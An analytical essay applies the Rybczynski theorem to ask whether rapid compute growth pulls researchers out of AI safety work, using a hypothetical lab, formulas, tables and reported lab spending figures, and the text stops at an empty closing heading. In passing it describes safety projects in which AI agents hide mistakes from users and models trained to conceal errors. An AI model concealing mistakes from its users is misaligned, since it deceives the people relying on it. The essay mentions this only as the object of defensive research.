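# Does more computing power draw researchers away from AI safety work? The Rybczynski theorem applied to AI research

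## Compute, research time and the question

The Rybczynski theorem is a result in trade economics that Tadeusz Rybczynski published in 1955. It concerns an economy that makes two goods from two inputs. If the supply of one input grows while the relative price of the goods stays the same, output in the industry that uses that input more intensively grows by a larger percentage than the input did, and output in the other industry falls. For example, when a country's workforce grows, its clothing factories expand. Its steel mills, which need a lot of machinery and few workers, lose both workers and machines to the clothing factories and make less steel.

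AI research also has two main inputs, computing power and researchers' time, and very roughly two products: models that can do more, and models that are less likely to do harm. Computing power at the leading companies has been growing about fourfold a year. If work on more capable models uses more computing power per researcher than work on safer ones, and the theorem applies, this growth would draw researchers out of safety work even if nobody had decided to care less about safety. Whether the theorem applies depends on how closely AI research resembles Rybczynski's economy.

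### Two inputs, two kinds of research

Compute means the chips and running time available for training, testing and operating AI models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, counts the AI chips running in data centres, weights them by how powerful they are, and expresses the total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. An endowment is the total stock of an input that a lab or the whole field has to divide among its uses. A lab's endowment of compute includes the chips it rents, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Researchers are also an endowment, because an hour someone spends on one project is unavailable for any other.

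Capability research is work meant to make AI models more able. Suppose a team suspects that a change in the training recipe will let models learn more from the same data. It trains a dozen small models of increasing size, half with the change and half without, and checks whether the gain holds as the models get larger. If it does, the change goes into the company's next large model. Such experiments and other preparatory work take up most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

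Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out how a model works internally) and safety testing. A typical project might begin with several hundred office tasks in which an AI agent could hide a mistake from its user. The researchers run a model through the tasks, read the records of what it did, and try changes in training to make concealment rarer. This also requires chips, but the researchers spend much of their effort inventing the tasks and judging the records.

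The line between safety and capability work is blurry. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer and also sells better, and legitimate safety research can speed up capability work. The economist Li Gan's formal model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this possible spillover as one of the things a regulator does not know in advance.

### Why more chips might pull people away

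A capability researcher with twenty ideas and enough chips to try two of them a week could try eight a week with four times the chips. A manager deciding where to put the next hire will notice that each capability researcher gets more done than a year ago because each has more chips to work with. A researcher choosing between two teams will notice it too, in quicker results and perhaps better pay. A safety researcher also gains from extra chips, but if the slow part of the job is thinking up a good test and reading the results, the gain is smaller and the gap between the two jobs widens.

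That everyday version of the worry is about individual productivity. Rybczynski's mechanism is a little different, and in one respect worse for safety research. New chips are useless without people to run experiments on them. If the number of researchers is fixed and all of them already have work, the people to use the new chips can come only from safety research, and they take some of its compute with them.

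### How large the increase has been

Anthropic, the leading lab that develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October ahead of a public share sale. The filing shows that its quarterly compute and infrastructure expense quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The expense rose nearly as fast between the first halves of those years, from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Third-quarter expense grew nearly fivefold. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and its nine-month totals imply about $2.05 billion for the same quarter of 2025.

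Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic bought much of its recent compute under short-term commitments, which the company says currently cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Some of the third-quarter jump therefore reflects higher prices rather than more compute. Epoch AI likewise found in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by around 30 percent in 2026. Over longer periods, spending growth understates growth in computing power, because a dollar has historically bought about 30 percent more computing power each year.

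Physical measures avoid both problems and are available for OpenAI. The power capacity of the data centres it rents grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI converts this into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, about a fourfold increase each year. The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, tripling in 2025. The size of the increase therefore depends on whether the theorem's "economy" is a single leading lab or the whole field.

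Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. But OpenAI and Anthropic probably cannot keep expanding their compute at the current pace for many years. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, a 20 percent share would reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips.

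The theorem applies to a rise in compute while the number of researchers stays the same. The labs were hiring throughout, so these figures do not yet measure that kind of shock. The relevant measure is how much more compute has grown than the number of researchers.

### How much of it reaches researchers

Labs also use chips to serve customers, and those chips don't draw anyone away from safety research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that investors had seen. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the share to $2 billion, and added the training cost to get $5 billion for research and development. The documents dated from September 2024, so the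 figures for the last quarter were projections.

For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI used a reported figure of $4.1 billion for training and inferred that serving customers took $2.7 billion, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative", but the company's later registration statement is fairly consistent with them. Gan uses that filing to derive an upper limit on the share of compute spending that went to paying customers. The remainder includes Anthropic's internal use and free use of Claude as well as research.

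| Lab and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, with internal use and free users | at most 38%, paying customers only | Gan |
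| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, with internal use and free users | at most 27%, paying customers only | Gan |

Research's share of compute appears to have fallen at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half went to research, its research compute rose from $5 billion the year before to about $8 billion. That is 60 percent more in dollars (and a larger increase in computing power), far short of fourfold. At Anthropic, if the 62 percent for 2025 also held in the first half of that year, compute spending on everything except serving paying customers grew from about $1.4 billion to $6.5 billion in twelve months, faster than total compute spending. Total compute is therefore a poor proxy for research compute, and any pressure on safety teams may differ between labs.

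### What has to be true

The prediction that safety research shrinks rests on several assumptions, and each of them could fail:

- Capability research uses more compute per researcher than safety research does. Economists call this ratio factor intensity. If safety work turned out to be the heavier user, the prediction would flip and extra compute would shrink capability research.
- The relative price of safety work stays constant. This is the amount of capability research that a lab or funder will give up for one more unit of safety research. Stronger models might well raise it.
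- Researchers and chips can both move between the two fields. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", in words that Gan quotes from the filing. People who have spent ten years on one kind of problem may be less fungible.
- The number of researchers is fixed and all of them have work, so that one field can grow only at the other's expense. Newcomers loosen this.
- Compute cannot do a researcher's job. AI agents that write code and run experiments break this assumption, because a lab can then use chips to add to both inputs at once.

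A web search and a search of preprints in late 2026 found no published application of the Rybczynski theorem to AI safety research. The closest work is Gan's model, in which a lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan asks whether capability research or customers should give up compute when a regulator wants more of it for safety. If a finished frontier model would let customers use all the compute that research no longer needs, the compute for safety should come from customers in the baseline case. If customers could use no more than their present share, some should also come from capability research. The model does not include researchers as an input, so they cannot move between capability and safety research, and a Rybczynski effect cannot arise.

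### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The complaint that compute "crowds out" safety research can mean that the number of safety researchers falls, or that safety's share of researchers (λL) or of research compute (λK) falls. It can also mean that safety work still grows, but more slowly than it would have without the extra chips.

In Rybczynski's setting, the number of researchers is fixed, so when some leave safety work, its headcount, its share of researchers and its output all fall. Real labs hire, so these measures can move in different directions. A lab that doubles its safety team from 50 to 100 while its whole research staff grows from 500 to 2,000 cuts safety's share of researchers from 10 to 5 percent. With compute, a steady share can hide growth in the amount available for safety. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, safety work that keeps a 5 percent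 share has twice as much compute after half a year.

Hiring also weakens the theorem's implication. If compute grows faster than the research workforce, and the other assumptions hold, safety work must grow more slowly than the workforce, but it need not shrink. Safety's share of the workforce would then fall, but it would also fall if capability teams recruited more people from outside for reasons unrelated to compute.

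Each outcome requires different evidence. Counts of safety researchers at two dates show whether their number fell, but measuring their share also requires the total number of researchers. Slower growth is the hardest to establish because it requires an estimate of how fast the number would have grown with less compute. A safety team that doubled in a year might have tripled if compute had been scarcer, and headcounts cannot rule that out.

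## How the Rybczynski theorem works

The Rybczynski theorem is about how much of each of two goods a country will make when it gains more of one input and the goods still exchange at the old price. Before 1955 most economists thought the country would make more of everything. If it acquired machinery, its machine-heavy industries would grow fastest and the others more slowly, according to McCulloch's encyclopedia entry *Rybczynski Theorem*. This was a natural view, because a country with more machinery is able to make more of both goods, whether or not it does so at the old price.

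The Rybczynski theorem comes from *Factor Endowment and Relative Commodity Prices* (Rybczynski, 1955), which examined how an increase in one input would change production, consumption and the terms of trade, the rate at which one good exchanges for another. Rybczynski first held that rate constant and showed that output in one of the two industries must fall. He then let the rate change and concluded that the good relying more on the growing input always becomes relatively cheaper. Economists gave his name to the first result, although the second was the point of the paper.

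Jones (1965), in *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models*, put the theory into four equations. Two set the price of each good equal to the cost of making it, and two set the supply of each input equal to the amount the industries use. Jones also let the two inputs grow at different rates, which made Rybczynski's result, where only one input grows, a special case. In *Thoughts and Remarks after 50 Years of Simple General Equilibrium Models* (2018), Jones recalls that the paper began when the head of the economics department at Rochester asked him to explain this kind of theory to Robert Fogel, a new colleague who was studying American railways. Smith and Wood (2023), in *Theoretical Underpinnings of ‘Land Abundance, Openness, and Industrialization’*, still start from the same equations, with minor changes in notation.

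### A lab with 1,000 researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 16,800 units of compute, where a unit is a fixed amount of chip time. A capability project takes one researcher and 20 units, and a safety project takes one researcher and 4 units. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Because each project occupies exactly one researcher, the number of researchers in a field equals the number of projects it produces.

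Let C be the number of capability projects and S the number of safety projects. If everyone has work and no chips stand idle, two equations must hold:

Researchers: C + S = 1,000

Compute: 20C + 4S = 16,800

If all 1,000 researchers worked on safety, they would use 4,000 units of compute and leave 12,800 idle. Each researcher who switched to a capability project would use 16 more units, so 800 switches would use up the idle compute. The lab therefore has 800 capability researchers and 200 safety researchers, the only split that fully uses both inputs.

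Now the lab gets 10 percent more compute, or 1,680 units, and hires nobody. Each researcher who switches from safety to capability research uses 16 more units, so another 105 must switch to use the new compute. Capability research grows to 905 people, and safety research, which uses little compute, shrinks by more than half, to 95.

Rybczynski's result holds even when the lab can change how much computing power each researcher uses. The lab could use the extra chips to give each safety researcher 6 units instead of 4, or each capability researcher 22 instead of 20, and leave everyone where they are. Rybczynski allowed for this by assuming that producers could substitute one input for the other to some degree. But as long as the relative price of the two kinds of work stays the same, no team has a reason to change its mix of researchers and chips.

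### Why nobody ends up with more compute

The argument has three steps, and the first concerns pay and rent. Suppose the market values a capability project at 30 and a safety project at 14. (The relative price of safety work is then 14/30, so one more safety project is worth a little under half a capability project.) Call a researcher's wage w and the rent on a unit of compute r. Under competition, the cost of a project has to equal its value. If capability projects cost less than 30, people would start more of them and bid up the inputs, and if they cost more, people would close them down. So:

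Capability: w + 20r = 30

Safety: w + 4r = 14

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 16r = 16, so the rent is 1 and the wage is 10. This calculation doesn't use the number of researchers or the amount of compute, so a lab with more compute faces the same wage and rent. In *The Heckscher-Ohlin Framework and the Craft of Economics*, Leamer (2009) calls this factor price insensitivity.

In the second step, safety and capability work each keep the same mix of researchers and compute. A safety team can often use compute in place of researcher time, for instance by having a model grade test results that a person would otherwise read. How much it does so depends on what a researcher costs compared with a unit of compute. Neither cost has changed, so the cheapest mix is still one researcher to 4 units of compute for safety work and one to 20 for capability work.

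The third step is the arithmetic from before. Once the two mixes are fixed, the researcher and compute equations have only one solution, 905 and 95.

Although the wage ends up where it began, researchers change jobs because capability teams can offer more than safety teams in the meantime. Suppose the new chips have just arrived, nobody has work for them, and their rent falls from 1 to 0.9. A capability team can now pay a researcher up to 12 and still break even, because its compute costs 18 instead of 20. A safety team uses much less compute, so it saves less and can pay at most 10.4. Researchers move to capability teams until all the new chips are in use, and by then the bidding has brought the rent back to 1 and the wage back to 10.

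A lab that assigns researchers to projects itself reaches the same result if it maximizes the total value of its research. Closing a safety project loses 14 in value and frees one researcher and 4 units of compute. With those 4 units and 16 of the new ones, the researcher can run a capability project worth 30, so each switch raises the total value by 16. After 105 switches, the total has risen from 26,800 to 28,480. Before the chips arrived, the lab would have had to close five safety projects, worth 70 together, to free enough compute for one capability project worth 30.

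Leamer describes the theorem as a property of weighted averages. At the start, the lab has 16.8 units of compute per researcher, which is the average of 20 and 4 with weights of 80 and 20 percent. After the increase, it has 18.48 units per researcher. If the 20 and the 4 stay fixed, the average can rise to 18.48 only if the weights change to 90.5 and 9.5 percent.

Unlike in the everyday version of the worry, no individual researcher gets more compute. The lab's average compute per researcher rises because more of its people hold compute-heavy jobs.

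### The original proof

Rybczynski made the argument with a drawing. In the lab's version, the drawing is a rectangle whose width is the lab's total compute and whose height is its total number of researchers. Each point inside it divides both inputs between the two fields, with safety's share measured from the bottom left corner and capability's from the top right. The lab starts at the point 800 units of compute across and 200 researchers up from safety's corner. The slope of a straight line from each field's corner to that point shows the field's ratio of researchers to compute.

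More compute makes the rectangle wider and moves safety's corner to the left. If neither field changes its mix of compute and researchers, the slopes of the lines stay the same. Safety's new line starts from the new corner and runs parallel to the old one. Capability's line starts from the same corner as before and extends past the old meeting point until it meets safety's new line, 380 units across and 95 researchers up from safety's new corner. Safety's line is now shorter and capability's is longer. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling the inputs doubles the output, the length of each line measures the field's output, so safety's output has fallen and capability's has risen.

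Unlike the lab's two equations, the drawing covers any technology with constant returns, not only projects with a fixed recipe. But it doesn't give a convenient formula for the size of the effect, so Jones's version is better for that.

### How much safety research shrinks

The formula uses only two facts about the lab. Safety's share of researchers, λL, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. Its share of research compute, λK, is 800 units out of 16,800, or about 4.8 percent. The first share is larger because safety work uses less compute per researcher than capability work does.

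Write gS, gC and gK for the percentage growth of safety output, capability output and compute. Growth in the use of each input is an average of growth in the two fields, weighted by how much of that input each field uses. The number of researchers doesn't change, so:

λL × gS + (1 − λL) × gC = 0

λK × gS + (1 − λK) × gC = gK

The first equation gives gC = −gS × λL/(1 − λL). Putting that into the second and collecting the terms in gS leads to:

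gS = −[(1 − λL)/(λL − λK)] × gK

For the lab, the fraction is 0.8/0.1524, or 5.25, so each 1 percent of extra compute cuts safety output by 5.25 percent. Adding 10 percent cuts it by 52.5 percent, from 200 to 95. For capability research, the fraction is λL/(λL − λK), or about 1.31, so 10 percent more compute raises capability output by 13.1 percent. The outputs spread further apart, in percentage terms, than the inputs did, which Jones called the magnification effect.

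An effect of −5.25 is large by the standards of trade economics. In an example from the textbook chapter *Factor Endowments and Trade II*, a unit of clothing takes 3 units of labour and 1 of capital, and a unit of food takes 1 of labour and 2 of capital. A country with 200 units of each input makes 40 units of clothing and 80 of food. With 300 units of labour, it makes 80 of clothing and 60 of food. The 50 percent increase in labour doubles clothing output and cuts food output by a quarter, so each 1 percent of extra labour reduces food output by 0.5 percent, about a tenth of the effect in the lab.

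Part of the difference is that safety research starts out small. In both versions of the lab, before and after the shock, one researcher leaves safety for every 16 new units of compute. The percentage lost depends on how many safety researchers there were. If the lab had started with 980 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers, with the same two recipes, each 1 percent increase in compute would have drawn away about 12 people, or more than 60 percent of the field. A 1.6 percent increase would have emptied it. A small field is therefore very exposed in this model, and its percentage losses can look alarming even when few people move.

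### Why similar projects give larger effects

The difference also depends on the gap between λL and λK, which is the denominator of the fraction. In Smith and Wood's version of the theorem, the difference in growth between the two outputs equals the difference in growth between the two inputs, divided by this gap. A smaller gap therefore gives a larger effect. So the more alike the two kinds of research are in their use of compute, the more strongly extra compute shifts people between them.

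A compute shock shifts the balance more when the two fields use similar amounts of compute per researcher, although one would expect the opposite. The table holds the starting split at 800 and 200 researchers and capability work at 20 units of compute per researcher, and varies only the compute that each safety researcher uses.

| Units per safety researcher | New units absorbed by each switch | Change in safety output for 1% more compute | Compute growth that ends safety research |
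|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −4% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | −5.25% | 19% |
| 10 | 10 | −9% | 11% |
| 16 | 4 | −24% | 4% |
| 19 | 1 | −99% | 1% |

The second column shows why. If safety researchers use no compute, each one who switches to capability work absorbs 20 new units. If they already use 19 units each, a switch absorbs only one more, so the lab has to move twenty times as many people to use the same number of new chips.

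If safety research used 21 units of compute per researcher, each 1 percent of extra compute would raise its output by 101 percent. A small error in measuring compute use, from 19 to 21 units, would change the forecast from a collapse in output to a doubling.

The enormous effects at the bottom of the table depend on the relative price not moving even slightly, so they don't show that safety research is in most danger when it closely resembles capability research. Leamer distinguishes a model's mathematical properties from its messages, and this result looks like a property. If rent falls to 0.9 and the capability team offers 12 per researcher, a safety team that uses 4 units of compute per researcher can match the offer only if the value of its project rises from 14 to 15.6, an increase of 11 percent. If the safety team uses 19 units per researcher and its project is worth 29, an increase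 of about a third of one percent is enough.

### When the lab is also hiring

Real labs add people as well as chips. If gL is the growth in the number of researchers, the same algebra gives:

gS = [(1 − λK) × gL − (1 − λL) × gK]/(λL − λK)

Hiring researchers expands safety research, while adding compute shrinks it. Safety research stays the same size when the ratio of researcher growth to compute growth, gL/gK, equals (1 − λL)/(1 − λK), which is 0.84 for this lab. If researcher numbers grow less than about 84 percent as fast as compute, safety research shrinks.

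We can get the same number more simply by holding safety work fixed at 200 researchers and 800 units of compute. One percent more compute is 168 units, and capability projects must absorb all of it. At 20 units per researcher, that takes 8.4 new researchers, or 0.84 percent of the lab's workforce. If the lab hires fewer, capability projects have to draw researchers from safety.

The next table shows the lab after compute has grown by 10 percent, with different amounts of hiring.

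| Growth in researchers | Capability researchers | Safety researchers | Safety's share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 905 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 4% | 895 | 145 | 13.9% |
| 8.4% | 884 | 200 | 18.5% |
| 10% | 880 | 220 | 20.0% |
| 12% | 875 | 245 | 21.9% |

Jones's general rule is that when compute grows faster than the workforce, capability output grows faster than both, and safety output grows more slowly than both or falls. Safety research keeps its share only if the workforce grows as fast as compute. If the workforce grows faster than compute, the pattern reverses and safety output grows fastest.

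However, the hiring has to be fast. If compute quadruples in a year, to 67,200 units, the lab needs 3,520 researchers to keep its 200 safety researchers. Its headcount would then grow by 252 percent, which is still 84 percent of compute's 300 percent growth, but the share of researchers working on safety would fall from 20 percent to less than 6 percent. With 3,360 researchers, the lab would have no safety researchers, and with 4,000 it would have 800. A difference in headcount of about a fifth therefore separates having no safety researchers from having four times as many as before, and few forecasts of a lab's headcount are that accurate a year ahead.

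### Running out of safety researchers

If the lab's workforce is fixed, a 19 percent increase in compute is enough to end its safety research. All 1,000 researchers then work on capabilities, using 20,000 units of compute. Economists call this complete specialisation.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows roughly fourfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every six months. At that rate, compute grows by 19 percent in a little over six weeks. Taken literally, the model implies that a lab with no new hires would give up safety research within two months.

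Past that point the theorem no longer applies. McCulloch notes that it requires the economy to make some of each good both before and after the change. The formula doesn't include this limit, so for a doubling of compute it gives a 525 percent fall in safety output, which would require 1,050 people to leave a field of 200. The formula also has to be recalculated as compute grows, because the shares change. At the start, each 1 percent increase in compute reduces safety output by 5.25 percent. Once 95 of the lab's 1,000 researchers work on safety, each further 1 percent increase reduces it by about 12 percent.

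According to *Factor Endowments and Trade II*, making both goods can be worthwhile only if the economy's ratio of inputs lies between the ratios that the two industries use. For the lab, that means between 4 and 20 units of compute per researcher. Within that range, extra compute changes what the lab produces but not wages or rents, so a graph of wages relative to rents has a flat stretch, which the chapter calls a plateau. The plateau ends above 20 units. If projects needed a fixed ratio of compute to researchers, any further chips would stand idle. If teams can adjust the ratio, capability researchers start using more than 20 units each, and their pay rises relative to the rent on compute. The everyday picture of researchers each having more and more chips applies above 20 units.

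The six-week figure is arithmetically correct, since with fixed recipes the relation between compute and safety researchers is a straight line all the way to zero. But the calculation ignores hiring, changes in how much the lab values safety work, and new ways of using chips. Ignoring these responses does little harm when compute grows by 1 percent, but when it grows by 300 percent, they may be larger than the effect under study. For example, a lab that had lost half its safety staff in a month would probably value the next safety project more highly.

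Trade economists have long known about this limitation. Markusen (2021), in *Global Comparatives Statics in General Equilibrium*, writes that the older algebraic work covered only small changes around a starting point. It gave the direction of an effect but not its size, and it had to assume that no industry disappeared. Markusen instead computes the whole outcome numerically, with rules for what happens when an activity closes. Doing this for AI research would require estimates of how teams substitute compute for people and how labs trade safety against capability. The theorem avoids the need for these estimates only by holding the relative price constant.

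So the formula is most useful for predicting the direction of change and comparing growth rates. Leamer similarly distinguishes conclusions that hold when the assumptions change from those that don't. A lab with many new chips seems likely to favour work that uses chips, even under quite different assumptions. The prediction that safety research will fall in absolute terms depends more on the assumptions, and a predicted date for its disappearance depends on them even more.

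### What the theorem assumes

Rybczynski listed most of the conditions at the start of his note, and Jones explicitly added competition and full employment. The usual statement of the theorem omits some of these conditions.

| Assumption | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| Two inputs and two kinds of output | Two cost equations give one wage and one rent, and two supply equations give one pair of outputs |
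| Constant returns to scale | The cost of a project and its cheapest input mix don't depend on how many projects there are |
| Competition | The cost of each project equals its value |
| Constant relative price | Wages, rents and input mixes stay as they were |
| Different factor intensities, always in the same order | The gap between λL and λK is not zero and keeps its sign |
| Mobile inputs of uniform quality | Both fields pay the same wage and the same rent |
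| Divisible inputs | The lab can move any amount from one field to the other |
| Full employment | One field can grow only by drawing on the other |
| Compute grows and researcher numbers don't | The increase comes from outside the model and favours one input |
| Unchanged technology | Input mixes change only if wages or rents do |
| No spillovers | Each field's output depends only on its own inputs |
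| Both fields active before and after | Both cost equations hold throughout |

Constant returns is a strong assumption for research. A safety team might run its most informative tests first, so that the last hundred projects are worth much less than the first hundred. If the lab then cut the weakest projects, the remaining ones would be worth more on average, and it would stop cutting before safety work reached zero. Capability research may instead have increasing returns if some experiments are worth running only at large scale. Extra compute would then draw more researchers away from safety work.

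The theorem needs each researcher and each chip to go where it adds most value. Within one lab, a manager can arrange that as well as a market can, so competition matters less. Across the whole field, the lack of a competitive market is a bigger problem. Charities and governments pay for some safety research out of budgets unrelated to sales of AI models, and they may value it differently than a lab does. If they do, there is no single relative price to hold constant.

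Assuming only two kinds of research also limits how well the theorem fits real labs. *Factor Endowments and Trade II* shows that an economy with two inputs and given prices generally needs to make no more than two goods, however many it knows how to make. As capital accumulates, it drops the most labour-intensive good it still makes and takes up a more capital-intensive one. A lab that behaved this way would run two kinds of project at a time and, as its compute grew, drop the least compute-intensive first. Actual labs do theoretical work, interpretability, safety testing and several sorts of capability research all at once. Leamer shows that an economy with three goods and two inputs can make all three at certain prices, but the model then can't determine how much of each, and the slightest price change makes the economy jump to a different pair. He sees no economic message in that. For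 AI research, it is a reason to treat "capability" and "safety" as broad averages and to be careful about applying the theorem to any particular team.

AI technology also improves, which makes the compute shock larger than a count of chips would suggest. Jones shows that reducing the amount of an input each project needs has the same effect in the supply equations as increasing the stock of that input. Suppose better software lets the same chips do 10 percent more work in both kinds of research. The lab can then run its old projects with compute left over. At unchanged relative prices, it ends up with 905 capability researchers and 95 safety researchers without buying any hardware.

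## How much compute each kind of research uses

Extra compute draws researchers out of safety work only if a safety researcher uses less compute than a capability researcher. In the invented lab, a safety researcher used 4 units and a capability researcher used 20. In a real lab, this condition holds if safety's share of researchers, λL, is larger than its share of research compute, λK. Both shares have to come from the same organisation, at about the same time, and use the same definition of safety research. Otherwise, a difference between them may only reflect how two companies label their staff.

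### Anthropic's 6 percent

The compute data needed for this test exist for only one lab and one week. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. One of its three measurements is how a lab divides its compute. About 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety research between July 13 and 20, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

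Accounts of the release give little detail on how Anthropic labelled its workloads. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, says that to check the figure, an outsider would need category definitions published alongside the result and a rerun of the classifier on a random subsample. An automated classifier therefore apparently did the sorting. Small classifier errors matter a lot when one category is tiny. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2 percent of capability compute as safety and made no other mistakes, the true safety share would be about 4 percent, and a third of the reported safety compute would be capability compute.

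Anthropic's counting rules, by contrast, lower the figure. IT之家 reports that the company did not count work that advances both capability and safety, or the separate compute that runs safety classifiers, which screen the use of other models. Anthropic therefore calls 6 percent a conservative estimate. Leaving out the classifiers seems right for applying the theorem, because running them takes chips but hardly any research time. Leaving out the work that advances both aims is a bigger problem, because nobody outside the company knows how much of it there is.

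The measurements also cover only one week. A large training run during that week would have raised total research compute and made safety's share unusually low, even if safety teams' work had not changed. Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes and says that comparisons between labs would need a common method and independent verification.

The reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 and Park describe it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. If IT之家 and Park are right, safety work uses a much larger share of the compute in research done by AI agents than in other research.

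Anthropic also warned against treating the 6 percent as a measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic does both kinds of work, and its explanation supports the theorem's assumption. But its comparison is with frontier training, and most capability research doesn't involve training frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. A capability researcher who tests ideas on small models may use no more chips than a safety researcher who trains small models to conceal mistakes and then tries to catch them.

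### The missing headcount

A web search in late 2026 found no matching share of researchers for Anthropic, and none of its three September measurements counts people. One reason may be that chips are easier to count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A lab can log every hour a chip runs, but to count safety researchers it has to decide how to classify an engineer who keeps the training cluster running for everyone, or a manager with one safety team and one team doing other research.

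The result depends almost entirely on the missing number, the headcount in safety research. The table below applies Anthropic's 6 percent to the invented lab, which gives safety research 1,008 of the 16,800 units of compute, and shows the result for different safety headcounts out of 1,000.

| Safety's share of researchers | Units per safety researcher | Units per capability researcher | Change in safety output for 1% more compute |
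|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33.6 | 16.3 | +32% |
| 5% | 20.2 | 16.6 | +95% |
| 8% | 12.6 | 17.2 | −46% |
| 10% | 10.1 | 17.5 | −22.5% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 19.7 | −5.7% |
| 30% | 3.4 | 22.6 | −2.9% |

If 20 percent of researchers work on safety, the lab looks much like the hypothetical lab in the previous section. At 10 percent, the predicted effect is four times as large. Below 6 percent, safety researchers use more compute per person than capability researchers, and extra chips draw people from capability research into safety. At exactly 6 percent, both kinds of research use the same amount per person, and the formula gives no answer.

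Anthropic presents safe development as its purpose, so it would be surprising if fewer than 6 percent of its researchers worked on safety. The effect is therefore probably negative, as the worry requires, at least at Anthropic. Its size is less certain because it also depends on errors in the 6 percent estimate of safety's compute share. If the true compute share were 9 percent, the effect at a 10 percent headcount share would go from −22.5 to −90. At a 20 percent headcount share, it would go only from −5.7 to −7.3.

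The hiring a lab needs to keep its safety research from shrinking depends less on what share of its researchers work on safety. If safety uses 6 percent of compute, researcher numbers must grow 96 percent as fast as compute when safety has a tenth of the researchers, and 85 percent as fast when it has a fifth. In either case, a lab whose compute quadruples in a year would have to more than triple its research staff. Because the safety headcount isn't known, this is probably the more useful way to state the result for a forecast.

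### Four kinds of safety research

Safety research varies so much in its use of compute that an average may not describe any actual team. Theoretical work, such as proving that a training method can or can't produce a certain flaw, needs little more than a laptop. Safety training, in which researchers change the model itself, needs the most. Researchers can test ideas on small models, but they have to apply the final version to the full-sized model, using the same infrastructure as capability teams.

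Safety tests and interpretability research fall somewhere in between. The compute for a test depends on how many tasks the model attempts and how long each one takes, and the tasks models can complete are quickly getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can reliably complete tasks that take a human 12 hours, up from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Testing whether an agent misbehaves during a long project requires letting it work through the project, often many times. Interpretability researchers run a model and record its internal activity, and they often train more models to interpret the recording. Their compute use grows with the size of the model they study and the amount they record.

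Few individual safety projects have published compute figures. Anthropic gives one for a project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measured progress by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. AI agents then closed 97 percent of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

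In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $18,000 on compute and infrastructure about every 25 seconds. In the first half of the year, it spent about $250 million a week on compute that did not serve paying customers. Some of that went to free users, but if most of it went to research, safety's 6 percent comes to perhaps $10 million to $15 million a week. One week of that budget would pay for several hundred $18,000 projects.

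So either Anthropic was running a very large number of small safety projects, or a few much bigger ones took most of the compute. The second seems more likely, though no breakdown is public. If so, the typical safety researcher uses far less compute than the average, and different safety teams face different pressures. A lab that cut its least compute-intensive work first would cut theory long before safety training. Its remaining safety researchers would then use more compute on average, making safety look compute-heavy to outsiders.

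### How cheaper compute could reverse the ranking

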